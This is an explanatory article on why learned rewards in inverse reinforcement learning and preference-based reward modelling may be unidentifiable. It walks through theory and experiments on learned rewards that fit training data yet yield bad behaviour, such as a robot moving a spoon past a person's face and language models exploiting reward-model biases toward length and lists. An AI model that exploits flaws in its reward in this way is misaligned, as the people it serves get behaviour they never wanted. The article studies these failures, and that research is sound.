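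Ordinary environments can pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square from 40 per cent of moves to 20 per cent was enough. They gave their algorithm the exact policies in these tests, so the results show what is possible in principle but don't measure how many demonstrations it takes.

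### Preferences that no environment can reveal

The person in the earlier example spends each morning at a gym or a café and each evening at a cinema or a library. Watching them at two levels of patience doesn't help identify their reward, because evening follows morning whatever they do. Adding 5 to the reward of every morning activity raises the value of every plan by the same amount, so their choices don't change.

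Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, because the time of day is like the weather in Rolland and colleagues' result. They call a part of the state exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the action or the rest of the state. An exogenous part may influence everything else, and its probabilities may differ between environments, but we can still add a separate constant to the reward for each of its values without changing anyone's behaviour. If it has m values, at least m dimensions stay free, and the rank with two demonstrators is at most 2|S| − m. In the example of mornings and evenings, |S| is 4 and m is 2, so the rank is at most 6, below the 7 that the test requires.

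An economic model in the same paper shows how much of the reward can remain unidentified. A firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, there are 400 states, so the rank has to be 799. Two environments that differed only in how volatile productivity was gave a rank of 552, which leaves 248 free dimensions. The 20 productivity levels account for at least 20 of these, but the environments were evidently too alike in other ways as well.

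Rolland and colleagues could identify the firm's reward once they supplied its features. With d given features, the version of their test described earlier requires a rank of 2|S| + d to determine the reward exactly. They supplied three features, which were the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its new investment. The rank was then 803, matching the required 2 × 400 + 3, and their algorithm recovered the true weights.

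The three features identify the reward because no weighted sum of them can represent a preference for high productivity in itself. If a designer added productivity to the list, the data would again leave its weight undetermined. A network that takes the whole state as input can also represent that preference, so it brings back the ambiguity. This matters if the firm later finds a way to raise its productivity, because a prediction of how much it would pay to do so will depend on the strength of that preference, which the data never determined.

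### Letting the learner choose

A learner that can design the environments needs only a few of them. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can set every transition probability and then see what the person does in every state. They assume that the person never makes a mistake and that the person's reward depends only on the state. The experimenter offers gambles to measure how strong the person's preferences are.

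The procedure first pairs up the states. In each pair, the person can stay in one state or move to the other, so their choice shows which is better. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way, then defines the best state's reward as 1 and the worst state's as 0.

In each remaining state, the person can now stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and to the worst state otherwise. Someone who refuses at q = 0.6 and accepts at q = 0.7 must value the state between 0.6 and 0.7. Each new environment halves this interval for every state at once. With 100 states, it takes 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to narrow every other reward to an interval of less than 0.01. The total is 21, and it grows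 only with the logarithm of |S|/ε.

Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Suppose an agent always heads for one square, X, and often passes through another, Y. It may value Y or merely be taking the shortest route to X. A maze with X far away and Y close by can help tell which, since an agent that values Y may now go there instead.

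One learner sampled a few mazes each round and picked the one that would rule out the largest volume of rewards in the worst case. After 25 rounds, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random still had an error of 0.97, which the selective learner had reached after 16 rounds. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of 100 mazes and the best setting of the algorithm. Random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because the agent's behavior in new mazes repeated information from earlier ones.

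Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the environment fixed and vary the task. For example, a driver may be equally courteous whether the task is to park or to reach the airport. The learner knows the reward for the task but not the background reward for courtesy. By raising and lowering the task reward, it can find the point at which the driver's choice changes. If background rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight tasks narrow each state's background reward to an interval less than 0.01 wide, however many states there are. However, each demonstration has to show what the driver does from every starting state, which requires far more data than one recorded drive.

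Usually the world sets the tasks. Amin and colleagues then let the person correct the learner whenever its plan loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that might be right and acts on the one at its centre, and each correction cuts away half of the ellipsoid. The number of corrections is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of features, or roughly the number of states if there are none. With ε = 0.1, ten features need at most about 1,100 corrections, and 100 separate states need at most about 121,000. These are worst-case figures, but Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any method needs a number that grows at least in proportion to d.

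A learner that has stopped making mistakes may still not know the reward. If the same task came up every day, the learner would need no more corrections after one demonstration, but the reward would remain as ambiguous as before. Even a learner that can choose the task's reward freely learns nothing about directions in which all the available options score the same. In the cup example, if closeness to the laptop and tilt are equal on every path, no choice of task will separate their weights. Amin and colleagues prove that accuracy improves in proportion to a measure of how much the options vary in their least varied direction.

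### When the learner has to find the features too

These results concern weights on given features, or a separate number for each state. There seems to be no comparable theorem that gives the number of demonstrations after which a network that learns features and weights together will have a reward close to the person's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour name more general classes of reward as future work. An earlier paper of theirs, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives a guarantee for learning one reward from several experts in different environments, but that reward is a separate number for each state and action.

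The proof of the 1/n rate would be hard to extend to learned features because it relies on a convex loss whose flat directions are the same everywhere. With ten learned features, the matrix M from earlier makes the loss flat in at least 100 directions, and those directions change as the features change. Measuring the error in the reward instead of the parameters could get around this, but the loss would still not be convex. The theorem does apply to features from a network trained beforehand on other data, as long as the demonstrations no longer change them. Its guarantee then covers the weights, but not whether the network found the right features.

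*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the nearest result for flexible models. Its method fits a policy to the behaviour with any classifier, then estimates a Q function by regression. The paper bounds the error in the reward separately for each step, and the bounds apply to general models, including neural networks. The demonstrator must take every action with nonzero probability, and the data must cover the states those actions lead to.

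However, the estimate approaches the one reward that satisfies a normalisation chosen in advance, so it can go wrong in the same way as an economist's anchor. If we require the two actions in the world of L and R to have an average reward of zero in each place, more data will only strengthen the method's conclusion that the person with the uneven reward is indifferent. The paper acknowledges that predictions for new dynamics or discount factors depend on the normalisation. It also suggests basing the normalisation on separate records of how good the outcomes were, which a hospital might have for patients on standard care.

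Theorists have started to address this gap for comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that existing theory for deep networks does not directly apply to the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, because one network must score both options. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) addresses guarantees for deep reward models.

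### Counting the candidates

Without a theorem made for networks, we can fall back on a bound that works for any finite list of candidate rewards. Suppose one of N candidates predicts all of a person's choices correctly, and the learner picks any candidate that fits all n examples. A candidate that gets more than a fraction ε of choices wrong has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting every example, which is less than exp(−εn). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore less than N exp(−εn). To keep that below δ, we need

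n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This is the same reasoning that gave the number of demonstrations needed to see every state, with wrong candidates in place of unseen states.

Suppose a person likes, dislikes or ignores each of five given features. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 if we leave out the person who ignores everything. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is (5.49 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 170 examples. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a standard version of the bound has ε² in the denominator instead of ε, and estimating every candidate's error rate to within 0.05 takes about 1,800 examples.

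Now suppose the reward is a network with 20,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits. There are 2^640,000 possible networks, so ln N is about 444,000 and the bound is about 9 million examples. The confidence level hardly matters, since the ln(1/δ) term adds only 60 examples.

In practice, networks need far less data than this bound requires. Finn and colleagues' cost networks were nearly as large and learned from about 30 demonstrations, although each demonstration contained many steps. The bound is higher partly because it counts networks as separate candidates even if they differ only in the last digit of one parameter. If 8 bits per parameter are enough, the figure falls to about 2.2 million. More importantly, the bound has to hold even for a learner that picks the worst network that fits the data. Actual training starts from small parameters and changes them gradually, so it tends to reach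 some functions much more readily than others.

We can allow for this by giving each candidate a prior probability before seeing the data. The term ln N then becomes ln(1/P), where P is the prior probability of the reward the learner ends up with. If P is 2^-1000, about 14,000 examples are enough, whatever the size of the network. But the prior that corresponds to training a real network is hard to write down.

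Even 9 million examples would guarantee accuracy only on choices like those in the training data, because ε is an average over those choices. Suppose closeness and tilt favour the same option in 99 per cent of the training pairs. A reward that uses one in place of the other is wrong in at most 1 per cent of cases, so it satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.05. In a kitchen where closeness and tilt favour different options in half the choices, the same reward could be wrong half the time.

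Lowering ε below 0.01 would rule this reward out, and would take about 850 examples for the 242 candidates and about 44 million for the network. But if closeness and tilt go together in every training pair, the mistaken reward has an error rate of zero, and no choice of ε will exclude it.

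## What goes wrong in practice when features and weights are learned together?

If a wrong reward fits the training data as well as the right one, the error shows up only when someone trains a policy on it. Researchers have seen this happen with simulated robots and language models. But we can't identify the cause from bad behaviour alone. The reward may be non-identifiable, there may be too little data, or the optimisation may have failed, either in fitting the reward or in training the policy.

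We can catch a failure in policy training by using the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and a policy we know is good. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this for several simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true reward of 1,237 with their largest dataset, compared with 3,447 for a policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward also scored the second policy higher, at 816 compared with 191. A better search for a policy that maximizes the learned reward would probably have found better running, so the policy training was at fault.

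### Accurate rewards and bad behaviour

On three other tasks, the learned reward itself was wrong. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced from none to all of its actions with random ones to get good, mediocre and terrible trajectories. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair, fitted a network with two hidden layers to 52,326 of these comparisons, and trained a policy on the learned reward.

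| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on it | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of a policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

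In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so better policy training would not have helped.

In Feeding, the network had learned a reward based on the spoon's position instead of its distance from the mouth. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, with negative values in front of the face. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows. Nearly all the trajectories approached from the front, where d rises towards zero as the spoon gets closer, so a reward that increases with d ranks them almost perfectly. But that reward also scores a spoon 10 centimetres behind the head above one at the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the person's face.

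The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference to the training pairs, where speeds were modest, but a spinning arm reaches speeds far outside that range, so even a small weight produces a large reward.

The 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 trajectories. Because the labels contained no mistakes, they all follow from a single ranking of those trajectories, which an ordinary sorting method could recover with about 2,400 comparisons. The learner needed more distinct trajectories. Some trajectories consisted entirely of random actions, so with enough of them the spoon would sometimes have ended up behind the head, and comparisons would have ruled out the mistaken reward. In principle, then, the problem in Feeding was too little data. Success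 there rose from 5.7 to 43.7 to 60.3 per cent as the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, but it never rose above 10 per cent in the other two tasks.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting data during training. They sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. These comparisons should have exposed the bad behaviour, yet the policies remained poor. Perhaps after each correction the network learned another wrong reward, which the policy then exploited, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

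### Removing inputs and adding them

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the gap between the arm's tip and the target and on the torque at the joints. The network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly, almost in proportion to the number removed. Accuracy on new pairs also rose slightly. The data therefore contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant, but too little for the network to learn to ignore them.

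Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the network built the wrong feature from a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Itch Scratching was harder still. The robot has to touch the right spot, move far enough from the last point of contact, and not press too hard. More data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. This input only summarized information the network already had, so the improvement suggests that the network had failed to learn the feature. It also supports Bobu and colleagues' case for having people teach features before the robot learns the weights.

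Leaving out a relevant input can be just as damaging. In another Feeding experiment, a policy succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward network's input included information about the food, but only 4.0 per cent when it did not. Without that information, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. More data would not fix this, because a network with no information about the food cannot penalise spilling directly.

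A more flexible network did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a measure of distance between rewards that ignores scale and shaping. On the training data, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one, at 0.210 against 0.233. On the states visited by policies trained on these rewards, it was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. A comparison on the training data alone would therefore have favoured the network that did worse on those states. Similarly, when Tien and colleagues added realistic mistakes to the labels, some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

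### When the evidence is there but the learner misses it

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses tasks built around known spurious correlations. In three of its six grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, but an agent that learns to value calm water can get that reward by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has a misleading position or colour in 90 per cent of the training environments. For example, most of the keys an agent must fetch are yellow.

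Chen and colleagues' remedy, IMPEC, keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's weights. It chooses the recorded trajectory whose rank would be most informative about those weights, then asks a person where that trajectory belongs in a sorted list. If the list already has 20 trajectories, five questions are enough to place the new one, and the answers imply how it compares with all 20, so each answer yields several comparisons on average.

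With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 on the simplest water task and from 8.7 to 17.7 on a version with lava. On the lava task, the standard method's returns had a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs, because some runs learned the goal and others learned the spurious feature. IMPEC's was 2.0. Every method did badly on the task where the agent has to go to a particular door. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as "not particularly strong".

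IMPEC used existing recorded trajectories, so on the tasks where it succeeded, the trajectories were varied enough, but the standard method had too few useful labels. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites both this study and Tien and colleagues' study as evidence that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. That describes the lava task well, but it doesn't explain why a network with all the necessary inputs never learned to recognise a scratch.

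### Rewards that give no guidance away from the demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations has a related problem. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that maximum-entropy methods learn rewards that overfit the demonstrations and give little guidance in states the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose a corridor has ten squares with the goal at square 10, and every demonstration starts at square 7. Training raises the reward on squares 7 to 10, but squares 1 to 6 can keep arbitrary values, so the reward may not guide a robot that starts at square 2 toward the goal.

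BC-IRL evaluates a reward by what a policy learns from it, rather than by comparing predicted visits with the demonstrator's. It updates the policy using the current reward, checks how well the updated policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, then changes the reward so that the same kind of update would have produced a better match. On two robotic control tasks, BC-IRL achieved more than twice the success rate of earlier methods in the harder tests of generalisation.

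More demonstrations from square 7 would not determine the reward on squares 1 to 6, so this is a problem of non-identifiability. The gain comes from choosing a different reward among those that fit the demonstrations. But we can't tell from success rates alone whether the older rewards were too high in the wrong places or just hard to learn from. If the reward on squares 1 to 6 is flat, heading for square 10 may still be the best plan, but a robot that learns by trial and error could take a long time to discover it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from easier optimisation.

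### Twenty-five reward models that score alike

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model with a new final layer. Pretraining supplies the features, the final layer supplies the weights, and training on the comparisons typically adjusts both.

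Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the result depends on chance. They pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Perfect accuracy is unlikely on such data, partly because people disagree about which summary is better.

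The reward models agreed much less when they had to pick the best of several new summaries. Given 16 candidates, two of the largest models from the same pretraining run chose the same one 57 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for two from different runs. Random choices would match about 6 per cent of the time. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one of the reward models, agreement about its outputs fell further, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

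But the models' scores were far from arbitrary. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above the average for a single summary. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the same choices 1.68 points above average, about three quarters of that improvement. The figure was 89 per cent for models that shared its pretraining, probably because they also shared some of its mistakes.

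Eisenstein and colleagues describe reward models as underspecified, meaning that training produces consistently good results on familiar data but variable results elsewhere. We would expect this if the comparisons don't identify the reward for unfamiliar answers. But they didn't vary the number of comparisons, so some of the disagreement, particularly over ordinary summaries, may come from too little data.

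One ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any comparison between answers to the same prompt. With a single reward model, this doesn't affect the choice of answer, but it makes the median or minimum score across several models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding a penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

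### Why models can agree and still be wrong

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose a model's error on some answer is b + p + f, where b is common to all the models, p depends on the pretraining run, and f depends on the later training. Let p and f vary independently around zero with variances P and F. The expected squared error for the average of m models is then

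b² + P + F/m if they share one pretraining run, and

b² + (P + F)/m if each has its own.

With invented values of b = 2 and P = F = 1, a single model has an expected squared error of 6. Five models from one pretraining run reduce it to 5.2, and five from separate runs reduce it to 4.4. Even an unlimited number of separate runs would leave an error of 4. Disagreement among models reflects only what differs between them, so it can't reveal p when the models share pretraining, and it can't reveal b in any group of these models.

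In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, combining reward models helped more when the models came from separate pretraining runs. They used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries and counted how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one. The rate was 85.3 per cent for a single model, 87.3 per cent for five models from one pretraining run and 90.0 per cent for five from separate runs.

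Averaging reward models did not remove the errors they shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the average of five reward models, about half of the language model's answers contained them. In the summary data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and training doubled the length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once answers move far enough from the training data. If longer answers are slightly better in the data, five networks may all score much longer ones much higher. Coste and colleagues had earlier reported that ensembles are effective against this kind of exploitation, but they used artificial labels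 rather than human ones.

Language models that write code show a similar pattern. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models deliberately incomplete task descriptions and sampled ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically for 50 to 73 per cent of the descriptions, depending on the model and the version of the test. In those cases, checking whether the programs agreed would not have revealed that the description was incomplete.

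### Ten sets of weights on the same features

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten reward models that scored the same answers very differently, even though they had the same configuration and were trained independently on the same data. For a typical answer, the variance of the ten scores was almost 4 or more. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied from model to model, so the models differed by more than a constant.

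But the ten models shared one network up to the final layer, so they had the same features and differed only in their weights. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more final layers, froze the rest of the network, and trained all ten final layers for half a pass through the data.

Because fitting weights to fixed features is a convex problem, ten fully trained layers would have made the same predictions on the training pairs and differed only in directions that the data leave undetermined. But the training was short. The learning rate was at most 0.00001, and the optimiser moves each weight by roughly that much per step, so a weight could move only about 0.01 or 0.02 over 2,060 steps. Software defaults typically start a layer of this size with random weights about that large. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left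 over from the random start because optimisation was unfinished. The experiment doesn't show how much ten networks would disagree if each had learned its own features.

When training the language model, Banerjee and colleagues penalise changes to its behaviour more heavily where the ten scores vary most. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model, the share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29 to 5 per cent. The penalty protects against errors in the weights, but not against a mistake in the features that all ten models share.

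### Separating relevant features from spurious ones

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to improve the features themselves. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's description of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one, which they call causal. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the features to make it fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original description, and a penalty limits how much information each can carry.

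CausalRM chose the better answer more often than a standard reward model did. Its accuracy was 85.6 per cent on unfamiliar mathematics problems and 62.3 per cent on unfamiliar dialogue, compared with 83.0 and 59.7 per cent for the standard model. The difference was larger between language models trained on the two rewards. The one trained with CausalRM solved 89.6 per cent of the unfamiliar mathematics problems, while the one trained with the standard reward solved 83.1 per cent.

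Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious feature by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers in the dialogue data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In the test data, 30 per cent of both kinds had the phrase, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. On familiar kinds of dialogue, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

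CausalRM could not have learned from the labels that the phrase was irrelevant. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred 16 times out of 17. People who really liked the phrase could have produced the same data, so the experiment made the true reward non-identifiable by design. A model that fits the labels as well as possible should reward the phrase. CausalRM did well because its design happened to discount a feature that the experimenters knew to be spurious. Discounting the phrase would have been a mistake if people had really liked it.

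The "causal" part of the description is therefore whatever the training objective retains for predicting preferences, and it doesn't necessarily contain the causes of those preferences. The limits on information seem to have mattered more than the adversarial predictor that is supposed to separate the two parts. When Yang and colleagues removed the limits, accuracy on the altered dialogue fell by 24.6 points, compared with 3.3 points when they removed the predictor.

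Their comparisons also show that reward models with similar accuracy on pairs can produce very different results when used for training. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the description without splitting it, was nearly as accurate as the standard reward model on familiar mathematics, at 66.1 against 67.9 per cent. A language model trained with InfoRM solved 48.0 per cent of the problems, against 67.8 per cent for one trained with the standard reward model. The InfoRM-trained model had often stopped giving its final answer in the required format.

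Reward can rise during training while true performance falls even when people write the grading criteria themselves, although researchers often take this pattern as a sign that a reward model has picked up spurious features. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on medical questions with written grading criteria. On a harder set of medical questions, an independent measure of quality peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score used in training kept rising to 72 per cent. Such divergence shows that a reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, but it doesn't show that the reward's features were unidentifiable.

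### Do pretrained networks choose sensible features anyway?

One objection is that most of the rival rewards are too contrived for a network to learn. A pretrained network already has useful features, and training tends to find simple combinations of them first. Tien and colleagues trained their networks without pretraining, so a network that could already recognize scratching might have done much better.

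The results with language models give this reply some support. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed far more often than chance, and even a single one usually picked better summaries. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best recent models agree with human choices 94 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a widely used test, and 84 per cent on its harder successor. Such results would be very unlikely if training selected rewards at random from all those that fit the data.

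But a simple reward can still be wrong. A reward that rises with the spoon's position is simpler than one that rises until the spoon reaches the mouth and then falls, and "longer is better" is simpler than a good account of what makes a summary useful. Using larger models did not remove the disagreement between pretraining runs in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, although their largest model had only 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Discretizing Reward Models* finds that accurate reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that language models can learn to exploit these differences.

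*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models trained on just 1,000 pairs learned to prefer harmful answers, and that this preference carried over to open-ended general questions. A harmless control dataset had no such effect, and language models fine-tuned on the same pairs showed the preference much less strongly. A general preference for harmful answers and one limited to the kinds of question in the training pairs would fit those pairs equally well. The reward models learned the general one, which is arguably simpler.

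## Can people teach the features separately from the weights?

Tien and colleagues programmed a missing feature into their scratching robot. The owner of a household robot can't do that, but may be able to show or describe what the robot should measure. Bobu and colleagues therefore propose that people teach each feature separately and then demonstrate the task.

### What a feature trace contains

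Bobu and colleagues call each teaching movement a feature trace. A trace runs from where the feature is strongest to where it is absent. The method assumes that the feature never increases along the way, so any two states on the trace give a comparison. The traces in their experiments had 31 states on average, which makes 465 pairs. These pairs all follow from one ordering, so they aren't independent, but they give the network far more to learn from than one number for the whole movement.

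The network φ gives each state a score. Training treats each pair like a choice under the Boltzmann model:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

It raises this probability for pairs in which s came earlier on the trace. For two starting points or two end points from different traces, it moves the probability towards one half, so that the feature is equally strong at every start and equally weak at every end.

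A trace ranks individual states, whereas a demonstration gives information only about the total reward of a path. Traces also pass through places that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space right above the laptop. And each trace concerns one feature, while a demonstration reflects a tradeoff among all of them.

This could resolve the ambiguity in the example of the two cup paths, where closeness to the laptop and tilt always rose together. If the person moves the arm away from the laptop several times, with the cup at a different angle each time, only closeness will fall on every trace. But if they straighten the cup each time they move it away, closeness and tilt will fall together again, and the network may learn either one or a mixture. A mixture would also make the weights unreadable again.

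Traces also don't determine how a feature's value changes between its extremes. Suppose the robot records three states at regular intervals, the person moves slowly at first, and the states are 0, 5 and 30 centimetres from the laptop. If the scores at the two ends are fixed at 1 and 0, the training loss is lowest when the middle state scores exactly 0.5. If the person had moved quickly at first, the middle state might have been at 25 centimetres, and that distance would have scored 0.5 instead. Both features rank the states correctly, but a robot weighing closeness against a longer route could pass the laptop at quite different distances depending on which feature it learned.

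### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep IRL on a robot arm with seven joints. In the harder of two settings, the robot started with no features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three features. For the three-feature task, their method used up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, or about 1,100 states, while deep IRL used up to 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states.

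Across 10,000 states spread over the arm's reach, the method with separately taught features learned rewards that were overall much closer to the true one than deep IRL's. When only height above the table mattered, deep IRL eventually learned a good reward, and the two methods produced equally good movements. With two or three features, teaching them separately also led to better movements.

The deep IRL network had no information about which features mattered. The traces came from an expert who knew the true features, and the true reward was an equally weighted sum of those features. So the comparison measures both the benefit of knowing the right features and how well traces convey them.

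Bobu and colleagues had also narrowed the problem by choosing the network's inputs. A full description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the feature networks often picked up spurious correlations. The researchers cut the description to 36 numbers, but the networks still learned some features poorly, so in the main experiments they trained each network on either positions or orientations. An automatic method for choosing between the two was right about 85 per cent of the time. For one complex feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, the network learned only the general shape from 27 inputs but learned the details when given just the 9 that mattered.

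Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than the experts', although a study this small could easily miss a difference. When the robot lacked only one feature and a novice taught it, the learned reward was still better than deep IRL's, but this advantage disappeared when novices taught all the features the reward used. Bobu and colleagues think the simulator partly explains this, because participants had to move a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, while deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. That may well be right, but errors in several features could also add up when the robot combines them.

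### Noticing that a feature is missing

People won't always think of every feature beforehand. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the robot start work with the features it has and ask for traces when a correction makes no sense to it. If someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence in those features is

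β ∝ 1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and the constant of proportionality is 1. Someone pushes the arm away from the laptop with a force of 5, almost all of it sideways. A force of 1 would have changed the height just as much, so β is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. That is below the researchers' threshold of 0.1, so the robot asks what it is missing.

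But people often push diagonally. If the same push has an upward component of 4, the smallest push with the same effect on height has size 4, and β is 1/(25 − 16), or about 0.11. The robot treats its features as sufficient and infers that the person wants the cup higher. So the test can miss an unknown feature when the correction also changes a known one, and the robot adjusts the wrong weight. A clumsy push also looks inefficient, so it can lead the robot to infer that a feature is missing when none is.

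A network can also learn a missing feature without anyone teaching it that feature directly. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, added one learned feature to four hand-written ones for a simulated car. Fifteen drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories, and the network learned from those comparisons. On a separate set of 75 pairs, the extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent.

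The network did not find a single missing concept, though. For most drivers, its feature combined speed, heading and distance from the other car, which the hand-written features already covered. For some, it favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. Suppose a driver's reward is 2h, where h measures driving straight, and the learned feature is −h. Weights of 3 on h and 1 on the learned feature give this reward, and so do weights of 12 and 10. Katz and colleagues trained the feature and the weights on the same comparisons, so nothing separated the effect of one from the effect of the other. Their result is good evidence that hand-written features can miss something about a driver, but we can't tell from it what they miss.

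### When people demonstrate only part of what they want

Even if the robot has the right features, people may not pay attention to all of them while demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attends to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ Φᵢ(τ))

The demonstrations depend only on the products βᵢwᵢ. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (w = −4) but rarely attends to it (β = 0.25) behaves like someone who cares a little (w = −1) and always attends (β = 1). If β is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about the weight.

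Their robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. It compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulations where the demonstrator did or didn't care about that feature. It then says which feature it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high β and the other features a low β.

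Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on average, on a scale where the best test trajectory scores 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far. The effects are small, but they suggest that extra demonstrations can make a reward worse if the robot hasn't identified the feature they are meant to teach. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't account for errors in detecting it.

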